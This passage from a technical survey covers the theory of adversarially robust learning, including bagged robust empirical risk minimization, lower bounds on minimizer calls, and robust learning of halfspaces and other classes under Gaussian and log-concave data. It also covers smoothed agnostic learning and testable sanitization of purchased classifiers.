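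On noisy data, Montasser's bound on the excess robust error is of order √(VC·log²n / n), apart from the term for τ. This is log n times the rate for ordinary agnostic learning.

### The counting proof

Hanneke and Shaeiri independently obtained the same bound on clean data and removed the extra logarithm on noisy data. They keep each example with probability 1/2, instead of drawing with replacement, and run RERM on the examples they keep. The exact version of their learner runs RERM on each of the 2^n subsets of the sample and takes a majority vote of the results.

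Hanneke and Shaeiri have a short proof for clean data. They start with n examples that some member of the class classifies robustly. For each example, they take the vote over all subsets of the other examples and check whether this vote is robust on the example left out. They prove that at most 60·VC examples fail this test, however large n is.

For each failed example i, the proof fixes a witness zᵢ, which is an allowed perturbation of xᵢ that the vote mislabels. Each subset of the sample gives one classifier, and the proof counts the witnesses that classifier mislabels.

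1. Half of all subsets omit example i. Since their vote is wrong at zᵢ, at least half of their classifiers are wrong there, which is a quarter of all 2^n classifiers. On average, a classifier therefore mislabels at least q/4 witnesses.
2. No classifier mislabels more than q witnesses. For the average to reach q/4, at least 1/16 of the classifiers must mislabel q/5 or more.
3. Record which witnesses each classifier mislabels. By Sauer's lemma, a class of dimension VC can produce at most (eq/VC)^VC such patterns on q points, for q above VC. Some pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least 2^n / (16·(eq/VC)^VC) subsets.
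4. If a subset contains example i, its classifier is right on every perturbation of xᵢ, including zᵢ. All the subsets in step 3 must therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples. At most 2^(n − q/5) subsets do so.

Comparing the counts in steps 3 and 4 gives

2^(q/5) ≤ 16 · (eq/VC)^VC.

The left side grows exponentially with q, while the right side grows only as a fixed power of q. For VC = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,600, so q must be below 60. The same calculation rules out q above 60·VC for larger VC.

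In a random sample, an example left out of training has the same distribution as a new one. A vote trained on n − 1 examples therefore has expected robust error at most 60·VC/n. For VC = 10, about 60,000 examples guarantee an expected robust error of at most 1%. To get a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − τ, Hanneke and Shaeiri train a vote on the first t examples for every t from about n/4 to n − 1, and take the majority of these votes.

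Step 4 fails on noisy data, where RERM can be wrong on examples it was given. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead compare RERM's errors on the examples in a subset with its errors on the examples left out. Their learner also uses held-out examples to learn what share of the votes the label +1 needs, instead of fixing it at half. This gives the bound that Mathiasen and colleagues proved for ordinary agnostic learning, with robust error in place of standard error throughout, so order VC/ε² examples are enough on noisy data. No bound that covers all perturbation sets can be better by more than a constant factor, because ordinary learning is the special case where the adversary cannot change anything.

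A learner can turn the vote into a member of the class if the class has a finite projection number. This is the smallest k ≥ 2 such that, for any finite collection of classifiers in the class, some member of the class agrees with their majority wherever fewer than a fraction 1/k of them dissent. For finite k, Hanneke and Shaeiri obtain a proper robust learner that needs (k·VC·log k + log(1/τ))/ε examples on clean data, up to constants. The class with holes, combined over all n, has no finite projection number, because a large collection of classifiers for the same n has at most one dissenter at any point, but no member of the class matches their majority everywhere.

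### The number of calls to the minimizer

The exact vote takes 2^n runs of RERM. A random selection of subsets also works if its share of votes is close to the exact share at every point, and order VC* subsets are enough for this. For a guarantee with probability 1 − τ, Hanneke and Shaeiri need order VC* + log(n/τ) runs for each of about 3n/4 values of t. Montasser picks t at random for every run, so order VC* + log(1/τ) runs are enough in total. Unlike the rounds of boosting, these runs can take place in parallel.

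In ordinary learning on clean data, three runs of an empirical risk minimizer are enough for optimal error. The learner splits the sample into three equal parts, trains one classifier on each and takes a majority vote. Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Majority-of-Three*, proved that the expected error of this rule is optimal, unlike that of a single empirical risk minimizer. They conjectured that the rule is also optimal when the guarantee must hold with probability 1 − τ, and *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (2026) proved the conjecture.

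Montasser shows that robust learning has no such shortcut. For every value of VC and every sample size, a learner that runs RERM fewer than VC* times fails on some class with VC* = 2^(VC+1) − 1. Its robust error on that class is above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, even though the data are clean. For VC = 10, a learner may therefore need 2,047 runs, no matter how many examples it has.

The case VC = 1, where VC* = 3, shows the obstacle. The class contains a huge number of classifiers f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, one of which has robust error 0. Many others also make no robust errors on the sample, so RERM will almost never return the right one. Suppose two runs return f₁ and f₂. The class is built so that there are points u and v with these labels:

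| | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | −1 | −1 |
| f₂ | +1 | +1 |
| every other classifier, including the robust one | +1 | −1 |

Neither f₁ nor f₂ distinguishes u from v, although the two points have opposite correct labels. The construction also picks at random which point is u and hides the choice, so the learner can only guess. With a third classifier, the majority is right at both points. For larger VC, any VC* − 1 classifiers together also fail to distinguish u from v, because half of them are wrong at u and the other half at v.

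The theorem applies to learners that access the class only through the classifiers RERM returns. A learner that can use a description of the class might need fewer runs. The construction also uses abstract perturbation sets, so it does not show that this many runs are necessary under ℓ∞ perturbation.

The following table compares the learners on clean data. It leaves out constants, the terms for τ and some logarithmic factors.

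| Learner | Radius of the output | Examples | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RERM alone | γ | can fail at any sample size | 1 |
| Boosting, 2019 | γ | VC·VC*/ε | n^VC |
| Perturb-and-smooth, 2022 | (1 − ν)γ | VC·(1/ν)^d/ε | 1, of an ordinary learner |
| RERM with smoothing, 2025 | (1 − ν)γ | VC·(log VC + d·log(1/ν))/ε | 1 |
| Bagging, 2026 | γ | VC/ε | VC* |

A learner without access to RERM could try using an ordinary learner instead. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, in *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, give a general way to do this when each point has finitely many perturbations. The number of runs of the ordinary learner depends logarithmically on the number of perturbations per point, and they prove that this dependence is unavoidable. If an adversary can flip up to ten of 1,000 bits, each point has about 10^23 perturbations, but the base-2 logarithm of that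 number is only about 78. An ℓ∞ cube contains infinitely many points, so the method does not apply to it directly.

### What this means for halfspaces

Halfspaces avoid most of this increase in sample size, because their VC* is of the same order as d. On clean data, each run of RERM is a linear program, so bagging takes polynomial time. It needs on the order of d/ε examples, without the log(1/ε) factor in the earlier guarantee for a single linear program.

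On noisy data, each run has to find a halfspace with the fewest robust errors, which is intractable in the worst case. Montasser's agnostic learner solves this hard problem only once, in its first run, which uses RERM to find the largest part of the sample that some halfspace classifies robustly. All later runs use only examples from that part, so they are linear programs. But nobody knows how to do the first run efficiently, so the 2026 results settle the worst-case number of examples without making agnostic learning of halfspaces any faster.

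### Worst cases and fixed distributions

Like the VC bound for halfspaces, the 2026 bounds are for the worst-case distribution, so they are compatible with the √d gap in the Gaussian model, where ordinary learning needs exceptionally few samples. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro noted in 2019 that learning on a fixed distribution differs from learning in the worst case, and that empirical risk minimization is not always optimal on a fixed distribution, even without an adversary.

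For some fixed perturbation sets, robust learning can also need fewer examples than ordinary learning. If the adversary can replace any point by any other point, only constant classifiers can be robust. On clean data, a single example then shows which constant is right, even if the class contains every possible classifier and has infinite VC dimension. In 2022, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro defined a quantity that characterizes robust learnability for each combination of a class and a perturbation set. Montasser's theorem confirms their conjecture that this quantity is at most of order the VC dimension. The quantity is defined using a graph that can be infinite, and nobody has yet found a simpler characterization.

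The bounds also do not imply that adversarial training of a single neural network will generalize well, because adversarial training approximates RERM, which can fail on its own. In experiments, continued adversarial training can reduce the robust loss on the training data while increasing it on new data. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing whether a vote among several adversarially trained networks reduces this overfitting. Their theorem does not answer this question, because it assumes exact minimizers.

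## Robust learning under Gaussian and log-concave data, 2024 to 2026

The lower bounds for robust halfspaces use distributions built to be difficult. If the points are Gaussian, learning a halfspace that is robust to Euclidean perturbation takes about as long as ordinary agnostic learning. Under ℓ∞ perturbation, whether this holds depends on the perturbation radius.

In this section, unless stated otherwise, the coordinates of x are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so x has length about √d. The Euclidean algorithms of 2019 and 2020 assume points of length at most 1, and rescaling the data to meet that assumption would raise their running time to 2^O(d/r²). Faster algorithms have to use the shape of the distribution.

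### Boundary volume

The boundary volume of a classifier f at radius r is the probability that a random point lies within distance r of a point with a different label:

Bdry_r(f) = Pr[ some z with ‖z‖₂ ≤ r has f(x + z) ≠ f(x) ].

The robust error is at most the standard error plus the boundary volume.

For a halfspace with ‖w‖₂ = 1, a point lies within r of the boundary when |⟨w, x⟩| ≤ r. Since ⟨w, x⟩ is a standard Gaussian, its density is at most 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.4, so the boundary volume, which is the probability that a point lies this close, is at most about 0.8r. At r = 0.05 this bound is 4% for any choice of w. Gaussian data therefore provide the margin that the distribution-free results had to assume. The most accurate halfspace has robust error at most OPT_0 + 0.8r, and a learner can compete with OPT_0 instead of OPT_γ.

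Any proper learner for Gaussian data is then automatically robust. A 2021 proper learner by Ilias Diakonikolas and coauthors runs in time d^Õ(1/ε⁴), compared with d^Õ(1/ε²) for improper polynomial regression. Lange and colleagues report that in 2026 Sergei Tikhonov and Arsen Vasilyan reduced the exponent of d to order log(1/ε)/ε², with another factor in the running time that depends on ε but not on d. For other bell-shaped distributions, nobody knew of a general proper learner faster than exponential in d as of May 2025.

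### Why ordinary regression gives no robustness

Polynomial regression outputs the sign of P(x) − t, where P is a polynomial of degree about 1/ε² and t is a threshold. The boundary of such a classifier can lie close to a constant fraction of all points. The standard example is the sign of the product x₁x₂⋯x_k with k = 1/ε². Its label flips whenever one of the k coordinates crosses zero, so a point's distance to the boundary is its smallest |xᵢ| among those coordinates.

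For ε = 0.1, the product has 100 coordinates. Each is within 0.01 of zero with probability 0.8%, so the probability that at least one is that close is about 55%. A halfspace has boundary volume 0.8% at the same radius. Regression doesn't necessarily return anything as fragile as the product, but its guarantee covers only accuracy, so it doesn't rule this out.

### Noise in place of an adversary

*Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Jane Lange and Arsen Vasilyan, May 2025) fixes the regression for a broad family of distributions. The distribution must be log-concave, meaning the logarithm of its density is concave, and must have mean 0, variance 1 in every direction, and tails that fall off at least as fast as a Gaussian's. The uniform distribution on a suitably scaled cube qualifies.

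The method replaces the adversary with random noise, whose effect is easy to estimate. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 10r to every coordinate of x. The local noise sensitivity φ(x) is the probability that this changes the label. A point is isolated if φ(x) is above a high threshold such as 0.8, so that its label disagrees with most of its surroundings. The learner works as follows:

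1. Find the polynomial with the smallest average |P(x) − y|, subject to two convex constraints. They limit the average noise sensitivity to order r + ε and the share of isolated points to order ε.
2. Choose four thresholds t and a weight for each, so that the weighted averages of the error, noise sensitivity and isolation are all small.
3. In each of the four resulting classifiers, flip the label of every isolated point.
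4. Cut the space into four parallel slabs, with probabilities equal to the weights, and use one classifier in each.

The learner needs several thresholds because perhaps no single t achieves all three goals, even though a random t achieves each of them on average. A mixture of about 1/ε² random thresholds would also work on average. But each cut between slabs adds a boundary, so the number of slabs has to stay constant as ε shrinks.

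Step 3 turns robustness to random noise into robustness to an adversary. Suppose φ(x) < 0.1 and z is within distance r of x. The noise distributions around x and z have standard deviation 10r and centres at most r apart, so the probability of any event differs between them by at most 0.05. At least 90% of the noisy copies of x have x's label, so at least 85% of the noisy copies of z have it too. If z's own label is different, z is isolated and step 3 flips its label to match x's; otherwise z keeps its label. Every point within distance r of x therefore ends up with the same label.

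The share of points with φ(x) ≥ 0.1 is at most ten times the average noise sensitivity, so the boundary volume is of order r + ε. The noise moves a point by about 10r√d in total, much further than the adversary can. This has little effect when the target is a halfspace, because only the component along w matters, and that is about 10r.

The output has standard error OPT_0 + O(ε), and the running time is d^Õ(1/ε²). Statistical query algorithms need d^Ω(1/ε²) for ordinary agnostic learning of halfspaces on Gaussian data, so robustness adds at most logarithmic factors to the exponent. However, this result is asymptotic. The proof requires ε ≥ d^(−1/7), so for ε = 0.1, d must be at least ten million, and the polynomial's degree is a constant times 530.

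The structure of the output can also help a customer who does not trust the company that trained the classifier. If P = BPP, meaning that randomness adds no power to polynomial-time computation, the customer can run a deterministic check on any point. The check passes only if no perturbation of size r changes the label there. If the company followed the algorithm, all but a fraction of order r + ε of the points pass. The check does not test accuracy, so the customer still has to trust the company about that.

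The correction step fails for classes only slightly richer than halfspaces. One example is a classifier that outputs +1 only in a band of width r/100 between two parallel boundaries. Noise of size 10r almost always moves a point out of the band, so every point in the band is isolated and the correction relabels the whole band as −1. If r is large enough compared with ε, this adds more than ε to the error.

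### A coordinate for the distance to the boundary

In November 2026, Lange and colleagues removed the restriction to halfspaces for Gaussian data. Their comparison class contains every classifier whose boundary volume is at most Kr at every radius r. If opt_K is the smallest standard error in this class, their learner outputs a classifier with standard error at most opt_K + ε and boundary volume of order Kr.

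A natural approach is to fit a polynomial P while limiting how much it varies within the ball of radius r around a point, averaged over points. This constraint is convex, but evaluating it requires finding the maximum and minimum of a polynomial over a ball, which is NP-hard. A limit on the slope of P everywhere would be easy to check, but it would prevent P from rising steeply at the decision boundary, as it must to approximate a classifier.

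They instead fit a polynomial Q(x, a) with one extra coordinate a, which stands for a distance. With labels written as 1 and 0, the ideal Q for a target classifier f would be this function:

- for a ≥ 0, it is 1 if some point within distance a of x has label 1;
- for a < 0, it is 1 only if every point within distance |a| of x has label 1.

At a = 0, this equals f. Its values at a = r and a = −r differ exactly when x lies within r of the boundary, so their average difference is the boundary volume of f.

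The training labels contain no distances, so the learner cannot fit this function directly. It imposes a condition on the gradient instead:

‖∇ₓQ‖₂ ≤ ∂Q/∂a.

Suppose a point moves in a straight line from (x, r) to (z, 0), where z is within r of x, and a falls at speed 1. The x-part then moves at speed at most 1, so its motion raises Q at a rate of at most ‖∇ₓQ‖₂. The fall in a lowers Q at the rate ∂Q/∂a, which is at least as large. So Q(z, 0) ≤ Q(x, r), and the same argument from (x, −r) gives Q(z, 0) ≥ Q(x, −r). Two evaluations therefore bound Q(·, 0) over the whole ball, and the learner only has to keep the average of Q(x, r) − Q(x, −r) at order Kr.

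Halfspaces satisfy the gradient condition with equality. If g is a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1 and ‖w‖₂ = 1, then the gradient of Q(x, a) = g(⟨w, x⟩ + a) in x has length g′, which equals its derivative in a. Evaluating Q at a = ±r gives g(⟨w, x⟩ ± r), which matches the worst-case score of a halfspace under Euclidean perturbation.

The analysis cannot guarantee that an accurate low-degree polynomial satisfies the condition everywhere. The learner therefore limits the average squared violation and then averages Q over Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If the average violation is exponentially small in r²/σ², this smoothing makes the violation small throughout the ball around most points. Smoothing at scale σ changes the target by about Kσ on average, so σ has to be of order ε/K. The necessary degree is about 1/σ² + r²/σ⁴, which gives the running time

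d^Õ(K²/ε² + K⁴r²/ε⁴).

The final rounding uses three thresholds and at most 24 parallel cuts. The cuts alone can add 24 × 0.8r, or about 19r, to the boundary volume. At r = 0.01 this is 19%, compared with 0.8% for a single halfspace, so the hidden constants are substantial. The paper credits OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with proposing the extra-coordinate method and a rounding argument that works for any distribution.

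With ε = Kr, the learner achieves robust error at most opt_K + O(Kr) in time d^Õ(1/r²). The smallest robust error in the class lies between opt_K and opt_K + Kr, so the learner is guaranteed to come within O(Kr) of the optimum. This is weaker than agnostic learning of the robust loss, which would come within any chosen ε.

The theorem extends to strongly log-concave distributions if an approximation result announced by Pierre Bizeul and Boaz Klartag in September 2026 holds. Learning a class this broad requires some assumption about the data. If the points are the codewords of a large error-correcting code, for example, they are so far apart that every labelling of them is robust, and a learner may need exponentially many examples.

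### Where the running time may not be optimal

When Kr is at most of order ε, the second term in the exponent is no larger than the first. The running time is then d^Õ(K²/ε²), which matches the statistical query lower bound for learning the same class without robustness. The table gives the exponent of d for this case, omitting constants and logarithmic factors from the upper bounds.

| Class | K | Robust learner | Lower bound, ordinary learning |
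|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean balls | constant | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
| Intersections of m halfspaces | √(log m) | (log m)/ε² | (log m)/(log log m) + 1/ε² |
| Boolean functions of m halfspaces | m | m²/ε² | m²/ε² |
| Convex sets | d^(1/4) | √d/ε² | √d/log d + 1/ε² |

At larger radii the second term dominates. With K = 1 and ε = 0.05, the first term is 400, while the second is 400 at r = 0.05 and 40,000 at r = 0.5. In the worst case the exponent is K²/ε⁴ instead of K²/ε². The lower bounds do not involve r, so they don't show whether robust learning at large radii requires an exponent this large or a better algorithm could reduce it.

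For halfspaces, the 2025 learner already avoids the increase. Its boundary volume is of order r + ε, which is of order r when r ≥ ε, and its exponent stays at 1/ε². The 2026 learner covers radii below ε. On Gaussian data, the two learners together achieve boundary volume of order r at every radius, in nearly the time of ordinary agnostic learning, provided ε is not too small for the 2025 proof to apply.

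### Competing with a classifier under random noise

Instead of assuming a Gaussian distribution, we can weaken the benchmark. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024), in *Smoothed Analysis for Learning Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension*, evaluate each competing classifier f on randomly perturbed points. The benchmark is the smallest value over the class of

opt_σ = Pr[ f(x + σz) ≠ y ],

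where z is a standard Gaussian vector. The learner sees unperturbed examples, and its output h must have standard error at most opt_σ + ε. Setting σ = 0 gives ordinary agnostic learning.

For a halfspace this acts as a soft margin. A point on the boundary counts as half an error, a correctly classified point at distance σ as 0.16 of an error, and one at distance 2σ as 0.02. If σ = γ/√(2 log(1/ε)), a point classified correctly with Euclidean margin γ counts as at most ε. Therefore opt_σ ≤ OPT_γ + ε, and a learner for the smoothed benchmark also competes with OPT_γ. For γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, σ is about 0.033. The same holds if OPT_γ refers to ℓ∞ perturbation of radius γ, because a point that stays correctly classified under every ℓ∞ perturbation of that size also does so under every Euclidean one.

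The method is again polynomial regression, and it works for any data with subgaussian tails, including the discrete distributions often used in hardness proofs. For intersections of k halfspaces with Euclidean margin γ and data in the unit ball, Chandrasekaran and colleagues also reduced the running time from the earlier k^poly(k/(γε)) to k^poly((log k)/(γε)), up to a polynomial in d.

Later work improved the running time for halfspaces to d^(Õ(1/σ²)·log(1/ε)). Diakonikolas and Kane (2026) proved in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Smoothed Agnostic Learning* that statistical query algorithms need d^Ω(1/σ² + log(1/ε)) when σ ≥ ε, even on Gaussian data. The exponent is a product of the two terms in the upper bound and their sum in the lower bound. For σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and hidden logarithms, the exponents are about 460 and 105. Both are much smaller than the exponent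 for ordinary agnostic learning on Gaussian data, which has a stronger benchmark and an exponent of about 10,000 at the same ε.

Their proof shows that the polynomial degree regression needs is also what makes the problem hard, which explains why every known algorithm for it uses regression. If no polynomial of degree below m approximates the smoothed halfspace, there are labels whose averages against all polynomials of degree below m look random, yet some halfspace still predicts them better than chance under the noise. Hiding the relevant direction among d dimensions then makes these labels hard to distinguish from coin flips.

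The noise appears only in the benchmark, so none of this makes the output h robust, and h may be as fragile as any other polynomial classifier.

### Repairing a classifier without knowing the distribution

Someone who already has an accurate classifier may only want to make it robust. *Testable Sanitization via Boundary Geometry*, a workshop talk by Zampetakis, Mamali and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a bank that buys a classifier for loan applications and must decide whether it is safe to deploy. The classifier might contain a backdoor, a hidden pattern that lets an applicant change the decision by slightly altering the application.

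A testable sanitizer uses samples of the buyer's data and can query the seller's classifier f on any input. It either rejects f or returns a classifier that is close to f and has small boundary volume, and it must accept if f's boundary volume is as small as the seller promised. According to Lange and colleagues, the method works for every distribution, but the returned classifier is robust only at a radius √d times smaller than the one promised. Zampetakis and colleagues show that this loss is unavoidable up to logarithmic factors. The permitted disagreement with f also depends on the boundary volume, unless the boundary meets further regularity conditions.

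The √d seems to come from a limit on the length of the sanitizer's random shifts. A random shift of length r moves a point by only about r/√d in any given direction, so if the sanitizer has to keep its shifts within the promised radius r, they can smooth out irregularities only at the scale r/√d. The 2025 learner for halfspaces could use shifts of length 10r√d because a halfspace depends on only one direction.

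### From Euclidean to ℓ∞ perturbation

All of these guarantees concern Euclidean perturbation. An ℓ∞ perturbation of radius r can have Euclidean length r√d, so a Euclidean guarantee must hold at radius r√d to cover it. For a sanitized classifier, this conversion further shrinks a radius that sanitizing has already reduced. If the seller promised Euclidean radius 1 and d = 10,000, the sanitized classifier is robust at Euclidean radius 0.01 and, by this conversion, at ℓ∞ radius 0.0001.

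For halfspaces we can calculate the ℓ∞ boundary volume directly. With ‖w‖₂ = 1, a point lies within ℓ∞ distance r of the boundary when |⟨w, x⟩| ≤ r‖w‖₁. As long as r‖w‖₁ is small, this has probability about 0.8·r‖w‖₁. The ℓ1 norm can be anywhere between 1 and √d, depending on how evenly the weights are spread. For d = 10,000:

| Weights | ‖w‖₁ | r = 0.001 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
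| one coordinate | 1 | 0.08% | 0.8% | 8% |
| 100 equal weights | 10 | 0.8% | 8% | 68% |
| 10,000 equal weights | 100 | 8% | 68% | nearly 100% |

Under Euclidean perturbation, all halfspaces through the origin have the same boundary volume, so the learner can focus on accuracy. It has to weigh accuracy against ‖w‖₁ under ℓ∞ perturbation. A proper learner for Gaussian data is therefore not automatically robust in the ℓ∞ case, since the most accurate halfspace may have high robust loss.

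The Euclidean learners still suffice when the ℓ∞ radius r is well below 1/√d. The 2025 learner, run at Euclidean radius r√d, gives an ℓ∞ boundary volume of order r√d + ε in time d^Õ(1/ε²). With 10,000 coordinates, r must be well below 0.01, whereas a typical coordinate has size 1.

At constant radii, the distribution-free search over all ways of drawing T coordinates works better. Its analysis assumed coordinates between −1 and 1, but it extends to unbounded Gaussian coordinates because only the T drawn coordinates enter the new score, and with probability about 1 − ε none of them exceeds roughly √(2 log(T/ε)). Multiplying T by the square of this bound compensates for their size. The search then finds a halfspace with robust error at most OPT_r + O(ε) at ℓ∞ radius (1 − ν)r. It runs in time d^Õ(1/(ν²r²)), where Õ hides logarithmic factors in 1/ε, 1/ν and 1/r, so it is polynomial in d when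 r, ν and ε are fixed.

Neither the Euclidean method nor the coordinate search is fast at intermediate radii. At r = d^(−1/4), which is 0.1 for d = 10,000, the equivalent Euclidean radius is 10, which makes the Euclidean guarantee vacuous. The exponent in the coordinate search's running time grows like √d at this radius. Zou and colleagues' 2021 analysis of adversarial training treats ℓ∞ perturbations directly, but its error bound contains a factor of d^(1/4).

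Part of the 2026 method adapts to ℓ∞. If the gradient condition uses the ℓ1 norm, ‖∇ₓQ‖₁ ≤ ∂Q/∂a, the same path argument bounds Q over the cube of radius r, and the condition is still convex. The smoothing step is harder to adapt because its inequality depends on the squared Euclidean distance between points, which can now be as large as dr². A direct adaptation would therefore multiply the term K⁴r²/ε⁴ in the exponent by d. At r = d^(−1/4), with K and ε fixed, that exponent also grows like √d.
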